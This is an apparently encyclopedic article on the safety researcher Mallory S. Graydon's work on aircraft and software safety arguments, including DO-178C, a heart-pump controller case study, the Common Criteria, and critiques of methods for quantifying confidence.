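# Mallory S. Graydon: a career in safety-argument research, from the University of Virginia to NASA Langley

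## Graydon's career and the practice of arguing that a system is safe

Mallory S. Graydon is a safety researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center in Hampton, Virginia. Graydon studies how engineers argue that aircraft, software and other critical systems are safe, and whether the methods for building and judging those arguments work. Graydon's earlier papers carry the byline Patrick J. Graydon. After a doctorate in computer science at the University of Virginia, Graydon held research posts at the University of York in England and Mälardalen University in Sweden. Graydon had joined Langley by June 2015.

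### One claim, two hazards and the evidence

Nobody can test an airliner in every situation it will meet, so its makers have to explain why the tests and analyses they did are enough. An assurance case is a documented argument, with its evidence, that a system has a needed property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The assurance argument, or safety argument, is the reasoning that links the evidence to the main claim. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, described a marked shift among European regulators, from mostly asking companies to comply with prescriptive safety codes to expecting developers and operators to make the argument themselves.

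Aircraft brakes make a convenient example. In a May 2023 talk, *Safety expertise matters more than you might think*, Graydon showed a sample entry from an aircraft safety assessment: during take-off the aircraft loses its ability to slow down on the ground, and the crew know it. They can pick a suitable place to land and shed speed and weight first, but the workload is excessive, and the entry classes the failure as catastrophic. That is a hazard, a system state that could lead to an accident. Suppose the engineers find just one other, brakes that come on by themselves during the take-off run. (A real list would be far longer.) A bare-bones safety argument might then look like this:

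- Main claim: the braking system is acceptably safe for passenger service.
  - Reasoning step: the claim holds if the design deals adequately with every hazard on the list.
    - First hazard, no braking on the ground. Claim: total loss of braking is extremely improbable. Evidence: a failure analysis of two separate hydraulic supplies, and an inspection of the pipe runs showing that no single burst tyre or flying engine part can cut both.
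    - Second hazard, braking without a command. Claim: the control software applies the brakes only on command. Evidence: test results for that software, and an analysis showing that it always finishes its calculations in time.

Engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly set out in a 1998 doctoral thesis at York. Claims go in rectangles, reasoning steps in parallelograms and items of evidence in circles. Rounded boxes hold context, such as the hazard list or a definition of "passenger service". Lines run from the main claim at the top down to the evidence at the bottom, and a reviewer can point to any line and ask why it holds.

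The first such question should be about the hazard list. If the engineers have missed a hazard, the aircraft can be dangerous even when every line in the diagram is sound. In the talk, Graydon described hazard analysis as guided enumeration, in which analysts go through the system piece by piece asking "what if" and may miss what they don't know to look for. In 1989, debris from a failed engine on United Airlines Flight 232 disabled three redundant hydraulic systems at once, and the inspection of pipe runs in the example above guards against a repeat. In 2020, all three flight computers on an Airbus A330 failed together as it touched down. Both aircraft had backups, but the designers did not know what event would disable those too. In Graydon's view, knowledge of such events comes largely from accidents, incident reports and older colleagues.

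An argument can also be weak because of its evidence. Passing tests make it likely, but not certain, that the brake software works correctly, because a test that nobody ran might have failed. Confidence is how strongly the argument and evidence justify belief in a claim, and a defeater is a reason to doubt the claim or the step that leads to it. In the August 2013 paper *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon distinguished two ways a defeater can work. A recorded case of the brakes coming on without a command would rebut the claim directly. Sloppy record-keeping about software versions would undercut the reasoning, because the tests may have passed on a different version from the one in the aircraft. In the same paper, Graydon compared existing ways of expressing confidence and found none that suited every use.

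### Certification with and without a safety case

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets the requirements for use. A safety case is one way to obtain it. For software, American civil aviation relies mainly on DO-178C, a guidance document for assuring software in aircraft. A company selling the same product to the British military and to American airlines would have to produce both a safety argument and proof of conformance to DO-178C.

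Under DO-178C, as Graydon explained it, a separate safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level, from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where a failure would kill several people. The level determines the objectives that the developers must meet. The developers plan how to meet these objectives and agree on the plan with their assessors. Brake-control software with a catastrophic failure condition would ordinarily be assigned level A.

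One objective carried over from the previous edition, DO-178B, still leaves room for argument. It requires developers to determine whether the source code is correct and consistent, including its worst-case execution time, the longest the program could ever take to run. Nobody can establish that figure beyond all doubt for modern software, and some ways of estimating it deserve more trust than others, so somebody has to decide what is good enough. Graydon mentioned anecdotes about developers who shop around for lenient assessors. If they are true, the decision depends partly on who the assessor is. According to Graydon, the decision to put a system into service always rests on a claim that it is adequately safe, whether or not anyone has written the argument down.

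Graydon does not oppose DO-178C, and concluded in the 2023 talk that it "might not be infallible, but it works … for now". Software involved in accidents had usually done what its specification required, and where the specification was wrong, the mistake often concerned the handling of faults. Much of the danger therefore comes from decisions made before programming, about what the software should do when something else breaks.

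Graydon also described an ongoing disagreement over the rule that no single failure may have a catastrophic result. Some engineers hold that the rule also covers a single design error, which would be a problem for an aircraft with two brake computers running the same program. Some of them think the rule therefore requires dissimilar designs. Others answer that dissimilar designs are not always necessary, or even helpful. Much of the relevant experience is in companies' private files. Graydon thought a back-and-forth argument was a good way to find out where such positions differ, but added that people need one only where they disagree.

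### Virginia, York and Västerås

Graydon came to these questions through John Knight, a professor of computer science at Virginia who worked on software dependability. Knight had been at NASA Langley before he joined the university in 1981, according to a *Speaker Biography* from the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). By June 2007, Graydon and Knight had published *Assurance Based Development of Critical Systems* with Elisabeth Strunk. The paper proposed that engineers build a system and its assurance case together (Graydon, Knight and Strunk, 2007). In *Software Process Synthesis in Assurance Based Development*, Graydon and Knight (2009) tried this method on the control software for a prototype artificial heart pump.

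*Success Arguments Establishing Confidence in Software Development* (2008), also by Graydon and Knight, adapts the idea of a safety argument to the development project rather than the finished product. A "success argument" gives reasons to believe that a plan of work will produce what the customer needs. Graydon and Knight used such arguments to find flaws in a planned process drawn from industry, and to examine two well-known ways of running software projects, the Spiral model and Extreme Programming. Graydon's other Virginia papers dealt with approving software for unmanned aircraft (2009, with Knight and Kimberly Wasson) and the place of safety cases in certification (2010, with Knight and Mitchell Green).

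Graydon began working with York researchers before moving there. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, a February 2011 paper by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, still listed Graydon at Virginia alongside Knight. Hawkins and colleagues objected that safety arguments had been mixing up two tasks. In the brake example, these are showing how the design deals with each hazard and showing why the test results deserve belief. They moved the second task to a separate document, a confidence argument that accompanies the safety argument, so that a reader could follow either without having to read through the other.

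By May 2012 Graydon was a research associate at York, in the same department as Kelly, Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli. Kelly worked on managing and reviewing safety cases, Hawkins on software assurance, and Habli on software safety and certification. With Knight, the four proposed that developers write explicit arguments that they conform to a standard, as they would for safety. If a standard requires "readable" code, for instance, the developer must decide what counts as readable, and a written argument lets others criticize that decision. They showed one complete argument to auditors from certification authorities in the United States and Europe, and reported that it helped the auditors understand some unfamiliar evidence about arithmetic errors. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the inventors' own account of a demonstration, not from a measurement. With Kelly, Graydon also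 examined the reasoning behind a published security standard.

Graydon then became a postdoctoral research fellow at Mälardalen University in Västerås, Sweden, investigating software components for critical systems, according to the biography in the August 2013 paper. Two projects paid for the work: SYNOPSIS, funded by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, and SafeCer, funded through the European Union's Artemis programme. Both addressed the cost of recertification, since a manufacturer that moves certified software from one machine to another traditionally has to certify it again. According to Mälardalen University's SYNOPSIS project page, the aim was to certify embedded systems from separately assured parts in heavy vehicles, construction equipment, avionics and rail.

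Engineers working this way attach a safety contract to each part, which guarantees certain behaviour if the part's surroundings meet certain assumptions. A brake controller might guarantee a response within so many milliseconds, assuming that it runs on a particular processor with nothing else competing for time. If the controller is moved to a lorry with a busier processor, the guarantee no longer holds. But, as Graydon pointed out, engineers asked to list the assumptions beneath their software do not consistently list all of them, or even most. Evidence that is good enough for one machine also may not be good enough for another.

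Graydon's main partner on contracts was Iain Bate. He was a senior lecturer in real-time systems at York, according to his Mälardalen University staff page, *Iain Bate*, and much of his research concerned systems that must respond on time. Mälardalen University's *Publications*, a dated list of 22 papers by Graydon, includes two 2014 papers by the pair on the nature and content of safety contracts. The second won a best-paper award. They also wrote on safety cases for the timing of systems, and worked with Omar Jaradat on how to keep a safety case's evidence up to date after the system changes.

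### NASA Langley

The first dated evidence of Graydon's return to the United States is a paper from a June 2015 conference in Rio de Janeiro. *Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) surveys proposals to write safety arguments in formal logic, and NASA's record of it gives Graydon's affiliation as Langley. The record also lists a Swedish grant, which suggests that Graydon worked on the paper both before and after the move. Graydon therefore left Mälardalen between August 2013 and June 2015. The earlier moves were from Virginia to York, between early 2011 and May 2012, and from York to Sweden, between May 2012 and August 2013.

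At Langley, Graydon worked with C. Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher who was also interested in what arguments can and cannot do. They tested published methods for calculating confidence and worked on Explicate '78, a project to write out the argument implicit in DO-178C. Graydon was becoming interested in efficacy, meaning whether a method achieves its stated purpose when typical practitioners use it. In September 2020, Graydon presented *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* at the European Dependable Computing Conference. Safety cases had been in use for decades, but researchers needed a hypothesis about their efficacy to have something definite to test.

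In May 2025 Graydon and Sarah Lehman both worked in Langley's Safety Critical Avionics Systems Branch. Their paper *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) reviewed proposals to use large language models (LLMs) to write or evaluate arguments that a system is safe. The branch also has a team that builds tools for mathematical proof about avionics, according to the NASA staff profile *Lauren M. White*. Graydon therefore raised doubts about formal logic in safety arguments while working in a branch that regularly uses formal logic.

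### The Overarching Properties

Graydon also took part in an effort to restate what certification is for. DO-178C and its companions were developed around conventional ways of building aircraft systems, and they fit some newer ones badly. The three Overarching Properties are an attempt to state what those standards' detailed objectives were meant to secure. Intent means that the behaviour the engineers have defined is the behaviour people want. Correctness means that the finished system behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the system not required by that definition does no unacceptable harm. For the brakes, a specification that ignored wet runways would fail on intent, a program that miscalculated the pressure would fail on correctness, and a leftover maintenance function that could release the brakes in motion would fail on innocuity.

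An applicant would then write an argument that the system has all three properties. Wasson and Holloway (2022) explained how to write such arguments in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*. Wasson, Graydon's co-author from 2009, was by then at Joby Aviation, and the Federal Aviation Administration partly funded Holloway's share of the work through an agreement with NASA. Wasson and Holloway offered these arguments as a plausible way to win approval where existing standards have gaps or work inefficiently, and did not intend the properties to replace DO-178C. In practice, the approach is therefore an alternative for novel systems and doesn't change how ordinary ones are approved.

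Wasson and Holloway avoided the terms "assurance case" and "safety case" because different groups define them differently, and wrote only about arguments. Their examples concern an imaginary subsystem, and they left questions of scale, training and day-to-day process for later. The guide therefore teaches a technique but does not yet show that a company could use it to run a certification project. They thanked 13 members of the Overarching Properties Working Group, including Graydon, for contributing to the text.

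Researchers have since applied the approach to harder cases than the one in the guide. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a July 2026 report, used the properties on a machine-learning system that lines an aircraft up with the runway, at level A, the same level the brake software would face.

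## Case studies of arguments for a heart pump, a security standard and aircraft software

Engineers who write an assurance argument after finishing a system may find that it needs evidence their design cannot provide. In Assurance Based Development, which Graydon and colleagues proposed in 2007, engineers write the argument while they build the system. Over the next decade, Graydon and co-authors tried this and several related ideas on real examples, including a heart pump, a security standard and the guidance for aircraft software.

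### Building the argument alongside the software

The developers begin with only a main claim, for instance that the brake software is fit for use in a particular aircraft. They then look for design choices and checking techniques that could support the claim, and ask what evidence each would produce.

Developers may have to show that their software always responds in time, which is hard if its tasks can interrupt one another freely. If the program instead runs its tasks in a fixed order, each in its own time slot, the developers only have to show that every task finishes within its slot, and existing tools can estimate this. That is a good reason to choose the fixed order, but the developers must then also show that the tool is trustworthy and that they used it properly. They continue until every claim has either evidence or a planned activity that should produce some. Graydon and Knight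 called this "process synthesis", since the planned activities together make up the development process.

The developers maintain two arguments as they work. The fitness argument concerns the software and will eventually support the decision to use it. The success argument concerns the project, including its budget and deadlines. Early on there is little evidence, so confidence rests mostly on forecasts. *What Goes Wrong With Software Development And Why?* (Knight, 2011) showed the success argument shrinking as the fitness argument grows. If all goes well, the proof of a claim replaces the forecast that the team will be able to prove it.

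### Control software for a heart pump

LifeFlow was a prototype heart pump, designed at the University of Virginia to support patients with heart failure for 10 to 20 years. Magnets suspend its impeller, the spinning part that pushes the blood, so that it never touches the casing, which reduces damage to blood cells. Software has to adjust the magnets continually. Graydon, Knight and Yin wrote this software using Assurance Based Development and examined it in their 2010 paper *Practical Limits on Software Dependability*.

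The program repeats the same short calculation 5,000 times a second:

yₖ = Dxₖ + Euₖ

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ

Here uₖ is the measured position of the impeller at step k, and yₖ is the set of currents to send to the magnets' coils. The controller's internal state, xₖ, carries information from one step to the next. A, B, D and E are tables of fixed numbers, and the software switches to other tables if a coil fails. The software has to finish each step within 200 microseconds. The requirements allowed no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation, or roughly one in 114,000 years.

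The team wrote 2,510 lines in SPARK Ada, a programming language that lets developers prove properties of their code, and 106 instructions in assembly language to start the processor. Only 579 of the lines did the control calculations, and much of the rest dealt with the hardware. The team stated mathematically what the program should do, then used proof tools to show that the code did it. Another tool calculated the longest time each task could take.

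The team also planned thorough functional testing but ran out of resources before completing it. For the study, Graydon and colleagues proceeded as if the tests had taken place and produced the expected evidence, and they disclosed this in the paper. Knight's 2011 slides show the testing as a step in the process, without this caveat.

The finished fitness argument had 348 elements in Goal Structuring Notation. The proofs and the tests each gave independent support for the claim that the software did what it should. The 2010 paper describes the process the team chose but not the options it rejected, so it gives little idea of how much the argument changed the design. It gives much more detail on how the argument was useful afterwards. The three researchers searched the argument for assumptions, and for steps where the claim could be false even if everything supporting it were true. They found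 11 general limitations on how far anyone could trust the software.

The largest weak point was the requirements. Of the 348 elements, 336 depended on the requirements being correct, which none of the proofs could establish. Another was the arithmetic. Computers store fractions to limited precision, but the proof method treated them as exact numbers, so the team had to assume that the rounding errors were small enough. The team also could not prove that one loop, which waits for the hardware to signal that a measurement is ready, would ever end, because the tools had no model of that hardware. For such code the team relied on inspection and testing, and since the functional testing was incomplete, they depended on inspection more than is apparent from the argument.

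This was one program, built by people who had helped to invent the method. It shows that a small team can use Assurance Based Development on demanding software, and that the resulting argument helps to locate the remaining doubts. The numbers in the 2010 paper are counts of lines of code and parts of the argument. They include no failure rate or comparison with a team working in the usual way, so they cannot show that other developers would build a safer pump with the method than without it. Experience with patients won't settle this either, because the pump project stalled. In an undated interview in Healthcare Global's *INTRODUCING*, Knight described it as on hold at the early prototype stage because nobody had found a manufacturer who could make the intricate impeller and casing.

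### Separating safety from confidence

The pump's argument claims 14 times that a tool is correct and that somebody used it correctly. These claims are important, but they concern the quality of the evidence more than the behaviour of the pump. In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed putting claims like these into a separate confidence argument.

In the brake example, a marker on the step from the test results to the claim about the software would point the reader to the confidence argument. That argument would explain why the tests covered enough cases, how the testers knew they had the right version of the software, and what doubts remained.

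Because the two arguments are separate, a reader may find the safety argument persuasive and never open the confidence argument. It is also not always obvious which argument a claim belongs in. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), used the general idea of separation, though not the specific mechanisms of 2011, to sort the objectives of DO-178C. Most of them separated fairly cleanly into those about the software and those about confidence in it, but people who saw the result repeatedly asked why the detailed software requirements were in the confidence argument. The exercise shows that the separation is workable on a large, real document. To find out whether it helps readers, somebody would have to give one group the combined argument and another group the separated version, then count the flaws that each group found.

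### Arguing that a product conforms to a standard

The conformance arguments that Graydon proposed in 2012 with Knight and the York researchers start from the requirements of a standard, whereas a safety argument starts from hazards. Such requirements have to suit many kinds of product, so they leave room for interpretation, as the demand for "readable" code does. One British air traffic standard requires that other software not interfere with the safety functions. Competition for the processor's fast memory could count as interference if those functions have to meet deadlines, but that reading is too broad if they do not. A certificate of compliance does not usually record which reading the company and its assessor adopted.

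The proposal's worked example addresses the DO-178B objective that source code must be accurate and consistent. The argument is divided by the ways code could fail to meet this objective: tasks corrupting each other's data, whole-number calculations overflowing, variables used before they have a value, and errors in calculations with fractions. According to the argument, errors of the last kind stop a program only when it divides by zero or produces a result too large or small for its allotted space. A particular analysis method can rule out both. The argument includes reasons for trusting the method's account of rounding, and cites an analysis report and three sets of proofs and test cases. An assessor might object that the list of four ways to fail is incomplete, or that the analysis method is unsound.

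The five researchers had written arguments of this kind with industrial partners for aerospace, automotive and naval systems, so they had good grounds for calling the approach feasible. They also expected it to make assessors' decisions more predictable and consistent, but gave only reasons for this, not measurements. One could test it by sending the same product to several assessors, some with a conformance argument and some without, and comparing how often the assessors in each group agreed.

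A conformance argument can show that a company did everything a standard required even if the standard requires the wrong things.

### Reviewing the Common Criteria

In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) proposed a way to examine the standard itself. Committees usually review a draft standard by circulating it and collecting comments. Graydon and Kelly thought this worked well for something like a file format, where the main purpose is to distinguish conforming files from others. A safety or security standard has the harder task of justifying the trust that people place in products that conform to it.

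In their method, the analyst first decides what people want to conclude from conformance, for example that a product is acceptably secure, and makes that the main claim. Each requirement then becomes a smaller claim with its evidence, and the standard's stated objectives become the claims in between. The analyst keeps the original wording wherever possible, even if it is confusing, and leaves a gap in the diagram wherever the text skips a step.

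In the second step, the analyst criticizes the argument a few lines at a time, looking for vague terms, hidden assumptions, known fallacies and "independent" lines of reasoning that depend on the same thing. The analyst also asks whether the standard should demand more evidence. Under Graydon and Kelly's rule, it should demand any useful evidence unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk and the confidence gained. In the third step, the analyst goes back to the standard and discards any problem introduced while drawing the diagram.

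They tried the method on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products. It has seven levels, and a higher level is supposed to give more assurance. Graydon did the analysis over several weeks and found 173 issues, then discarded 52 of them in the third step. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and 33 were mostly vague wording. Among those that Graydon and Kelly considered most serious were these:

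- Evaluators may examine source code closely, but the standard did not require complete evidence that the developers had built the delivered product from that code. If they hadn't, the examination would reveal nothing about the product. Graydon and Kelly suggested automating the build and keeping its logs.
- At the two highest levels, one stated objective was to confirm "exhaustive" testing of the product's security interfaces. The actual requirement was for "complete" testing, and a note in the standard conceded that this is not strictly exhaustive.
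- The search for vulnerabilities had to be "focused" at one level and "methodical" at higher ones. The standard defined neither word, so a buyer could not know how much more confidence the second deserved.

Before starting, Graydon and Kelly decided that a discard rate below 10% would be excellent and one above 90% would make the method infeasible. The actual rate was 30%, which is respectable, although the 90% limit was generous. They also set a low bar for usefulness, since the method would pass if it found any interesting issue in a standard that people had already reviewed and revised several times. They acknowledged that they had no objective way to decide what was interesting, and printed 15 examples so that readers could judge.

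Graydon was not a security specialist, and left out one of the planned checks, a systematic search for bad experiences with similar products. Graydon and Kelly argued that this lack of security expertise should have made interesting findings less likely. That is reasonable, since a newcomer may miss problems, but a newcomer may also ask for evidence that a specialist would consider unnecessary. They also left out the companion manual on how evaluators should apply the standard, because they thought a standard should be clear by itself. The manual could have resolved some of the vagueness, though not always in a reassuring way. For example, the standard required developers at the middle levels to have "tested" every security interface but didn't define the word, and the manual used the least demanding interpretation.

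The trial therefore shows that the method can find problems that survived earlier rounds of review. Graydon and Kelly said that the trial was not a direct comparison. Another careful reader with several weeks but no method might have found many of the same problems, and a second analyst using the method might have produced a rather different list.

### The argument inside DO-178C

Explicate '78 similarly examined why anyone should believe that aircraft software developed under DO-178C is safe enough to fly. NASA Langley and the FAA agreed on the project in September 2012. The first document in the series appeared in 1982, and the 1992 edition, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite. DO-178C, finished in 2011, was mostly an update, because its committee was told to stay compatible with DO-178B where it could. A company following DO-178C today therefore follows many decisions made in 1992 or earlier,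 often without a written explanation of the reasons.

Holloway and Graydon set out to write down the argument that DO-178C implies. They adopted three rules: stay faithful to the text, speculate as little as possible, and finish the argument before judging it. DO-178C describes many activities for developers to carry out but also allows them to propose alternatives, so staying faithful to the text meant leaving out nearly all of these activities. The argument's claims come from the document's objectives.

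The argument for Level D, the least critical level that has any objectives, shows the general structure. Its main claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This is supported by the claims that the high-level requirements properly reflect what the aircraft system needs from the software and that the finished program properly reflects those requirements. Both supporting claims are about correctness, whereas the main claim is partly about safety, and a correct program can still be dangerous if its requirements call for the wrong thing. The supporting claims are therefore sufficient only because DO-178C assumes that a separate safety process has examined the requirements, including any that the programmers added during development.

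This dependence on outside work was the first of the report's main findings. If the safety process wrongly assigns Level D to brake software that could cause a crash, the developers can meet every Level D objective and still miss critical errors. The second finding was that everything depends on correct system requirements, which was also the largest weakness in the heart pump's argument. Holloway and Graydon noted that aviation specialists understand this well, but warned that DO-178C alone would work badly in other industries if their programmers usually write their own requirements.

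The third finding concerned the project's documents, which supply the evidence for every claim. According to DO-178C, these documents should be complete, unambiguous and easy to modify, among other things. But no objective requires developers to show that the software requirements are complete. Assessors may differ in how much proof of completeness they demand, and Holloway and Graydon thought this might explain some anecdotes about approvals taking very different amounts of effort.

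They also had trouble finding the reasons behind the objectives. For Level D, developers have to show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can be traced back to their origins. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why this is enough. Because Holloway and Graydon had ruled out guessing, they could write only that showing these three things is sufficient for Level D. The committee had earlier tried to produce a full rationale. Its members largely agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why. The lack of stated reasons is probably the most important finding, because an engineer who wants to replace an objective with something better has to know what the objective was for.

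Because of the rule against speculation, Holloway and Graydon also did not quantify the strength of the argument. In their qualitative judgment, the main arguments seemed generally adequate, provided that the separate safety process worked as intended. They could not judge whether the more detailed arguments were adequate, because that depends on the documents and circumstances of an actual project.

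As evidence that they had captured the argument accurately, Holloway and Graydon reported that nobody had expressed strong doubts when they presented it in public, and that two people within the project had reviewed it thoroughly. They corrected several small errors that the internal reviews found. The absence of strong doubts from an audience is weak support for an argument that takes up much of a 191-page report, and Holloway and Graydon did not insist that their version was the only possible one or the best. The project shows that two experts can reconstruct a usable argument from DO-178C and learn from doing so, but it did not test whether developers or assessors make better decisions with the argument than with the guidance alone.

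Holloway and Graydon concluded that an approval process built entirely on assurance cases seemed feasible, and their work contributed to the first draft of the Overarching Properties. Their argument lacked project details, so they also suggested a follow-on project to create an assurance case for a realistic software product.

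## Counterexamples to calculating confidence in safety arguments

When Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument in DO-178C, they described its strength in words rather than as a number. Other researchers have been proposing ways to calculate such a number since the 1990s. An analyst rates each item of evidence, and software combines the ratings into a figure for the main claim, such as 90% confidence that the brakes are safe. Graydon examined such proposals in 2013, and again with Holloway in 2016, and found little evidence that the figures can be trusted.

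### Five ways to express confidence

In the 2013 paper written at Mälardalen, Graydon compared five ways of expressing confidence:

- Safety integrity levels, such as levels A to E in DO-178C.
- Probability distributions of failure rates. Experts state how strongly they believe in each possible rate, and the spread should narrow as evidence comes in.
- Bayesian belief networks, which calculate the probability of a claim from the probabilities of the things it depends on.
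- Safety assurance levels, a small set of grades that analysts attach to the claims in a safety argument.
- Baconian probability, a count of the known defeaters that engineers have eliminated, such as "three of four".

Graydon then considered five uses for them: judging a safety case, judging a standard, judging whether a product conforms to a standard, reusing a component in the kind of system it was built for, and reusing it in another kind. From these uses, Graydon derived ten requirements. For example, an assessor must be able to tell whether confidence is high enough to release a system, given the harm that would follow from being wrong. Reuse is especially demanding because the people who certify the component and the people who install it must understand the scale in the same way.

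None of the five suited every use. One industrial standard lets developers combine two independent components at one integrity level and claim the next level up, but Graydon knew of no evidence that this is valid wherever engineers apply the standard. "Three of four defeaters eliminated" means little unless the reader knows what the fourth is and how thoroughly anyone searched for others. For critical software, the probabilities are largely expert opinion expressed as numbers, and experts differ. Graydon cited an exercise by Robin Bloomfield and colleagues in which 12 experts estimated how often a system would fail, then revised their estimates after seeing each other's reasons. Three still estimated a very high failure rate, and the other nine experts' average estimates appeared to spread over two or three orders of magnitude.

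Graydon suggested an experiment to find out whether Bayesian networks help. Researchers would randomly divide volunteer safety experts into two groups and show everyone the same certification evidence. One group would estimate confidence in the main claim with a Bayesian network, the other with something simpler, such as traffic-light grades on each claim. The researchers would measure how closely the estimates within each group agreed, because estimates that differ cannot all be right, though agreement would not prove them accurate. Participants would also rate their trust in their own estimates from 1 to 10, in case the network made people more confident without making them more accurate.

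### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

A Bayesian network is a diagram of statements that may be true or false, with arrows showing which depend on which. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the brake software is correct before testing. Correct software would pass the tests 99% of the time, and faulty software 20% of the time. If the software passes, the probability that it is correct rises to about 98%. If it fails, the probability drops to about 10%. A network links many such steps, so a change to one probability can alter others. The analyst has to supply a table of probabilities for every step.

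In ordinary probability, 80% belief in a claim means 20% belief that it is false. Dempster–Shafer theory also allows for ignorance. An analyst might assign 0.8 to the claim being true and 0.1 to it being false, and leave 0.1 unassigned because the evidence does not settle the matter. The theory has rules for combining such judgments from separate sources, but researchers have proposed many variants of these rules, which can give different answers.

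Both are respectable mathematics, but it was unclear whether an engineer who applied them to a safety argument would get a figure good enough to base a decision on.

### Twelve techniques and their published examples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve techniques described in fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used a weighted average. Most of the inventors had shown that their technique gave a plausible answer for a single example. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then changed it slightly to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They kept the inventors' own weights and formulas wherever possible, so that nobody could easily dismiss the result as a misuse of the technique.

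The reproduction also revealed that one published table contained a wrong value, which its authors acknowledged, and that another paper's printed results did not follow from its printed inputs.

They found counterexamples for nine techniques. For two of the others, the papers had no repeatable worked example. For the last, by Chris Hobbs and Martin Lloyd, they reproduced part of the calculation but did not understand its claims well enough to vary them fairly. One claim, that "application development information is available", could be up to 20% true even if the safety manual never defined a safe state for the system. Nobody could properly apply the test to these three techniques, so the lack of counterexamples does not mean they passed.

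### Twenty-one hazards

The most detailed counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer technique by Anaheed Ayoub and three colleagues. It gives each claim a "sufficiency" (the support for it), an "insufficiency" (the case against it) and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. The original example had two hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended it to 21, a more realistic number.

A formal proof shows that the design has eliminated each of the first 20 hazards, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.800. A failure analysis and some tests support the claim that the last hazard is rare enough, with sufficiencies of 0.700 and 0.500. Under the combination rule, two independent items of evidence reinforce each other, so this claim scores 0.815. The main claim, that the design deals with all the hazards, receives the average:

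(20 × 0.800 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose somebody typed the wrong premises into the proof tool for hazard 20, so that the proof does not show what it should. Its sufficiency drops to 0.050. The average hardly moves:

(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

In another variant, all the proofs are sound, but operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows. The result is 0.777. Ayoub and colleagues gave no exact pass mark, but they had rejected an argument because its uncertainty was high relative to its sufficiency. The uncertainty is below 0.1 for all three arguments here, so they all pass, including the one for a system known to be dangerous.

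Graydon and Holloway found this kind of masking in six of the twelve techniques. An engineer would ordinarily investigate a bad proof or a failed test before deciding anything, but might skip this if the total confidence looked reassuring.

They also kept the bad proof and merged hazards 1 to 19 into one broadly defined hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. They reported that sufficiency then fell from 0.765 to 0.079 and uncertainty rose to 0.868, making an acceptable argument unacceptable. These figures appear to be wrong. Only three hazards remain after the merger, so the technique's own formula gives (0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555, with an uncertainty of 0.075. Dividing by 21 instead of 3 gives the printed numbers. With the corrected figures, the argument would still pass. A milder form of the criticism still holds, because a drop from 0.765 to 0.555 is large when only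 the grouping of hazards has changed.

Techniques that multiply instead of averaging have the opposite problem. Graydon and Holloway applied one, by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski, to a hypothetical system with 20 hazards. They supposed that an analyst was certain that engineers had dealt with four of the hazards, had very high confidence about 13 and had high confidence about three. The calculation gave very low confidence in the system. It gave the same result when the analyst was certain about 19 hazards and had almost no evidence about the remaining one. A regulator who rejected the second system because of its score would also have to reject the first.

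### Hazard lists, incompetent engineers and other cases

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues illustrate their Bayesian technique with an argument that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated hazards A and B. The argument depends heavily on A and B being the only hazards. With 99.9% confidence that the list is complete, the technique gives 89.996% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in the list to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.404%, which is too high for someone who thinks the designers have almost certainly missed a hazard.

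Another Bayesian method estimates how often a system fails and how severe its failures are, then combines the two estimates. The combined estimate does not show which failures are severe. They constructed two systems for which the method gave the same result, even though the worst failure had a frequency of one in a billion in one system and one in a thousand in the other.

A third example concerns a technique by Sunil Nair and colleagues, which builds on the idea of a separate confidence argument. Analysts assess a hazard list by answering questions such as whether a different person checked it, whether the workshops have attendance records, and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get top marks on every question, because that record counts as information about their competence. This problem is partly due to badly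 worded questions, which the inventors could fix. The masking and the hazard-list result are more serious because they come from the way the techniques combine judgments.

### The two studies with people

Only two of the techniques came with any empirical assessment. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to assess simple arguments and compared their answers with the calculated ones. The two typically differed by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on the rating scale, depending on the type of argument. This was about as much as the students' own answers differed when they assessed the same argument twice (0.62 to 1.03 steps).

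Graydon and Holloway called this encouraging but pointed out that the experimenters had used the same answers to set the technique's parameters and to test it. The technique should therefore fit those answers fairly well. The students, about ten for each type of argument, may also reason differently from experienced assessors, and people in general may misjudge such arguments.

Nair and colleagues gave a presentation to 21 safety experts, whom they had chosen personally or recruited through LinkedIn. When asked whether the technique would lead to more accurate assessments, four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. Respondents often try to please researchers, and these experts had no data on accuracy, so the survey measured whether the idea appealed to them.

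Graydon and Holloway placed the burden of proof on the inventors, as Graydon later did with LLM tools, and proposed three tests for future work:

- Different analysts who apply the technique to the same argument should get similar results. This is necessary but not enough, since a technique that always answered "medium" would pass.
- Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also get similar results.
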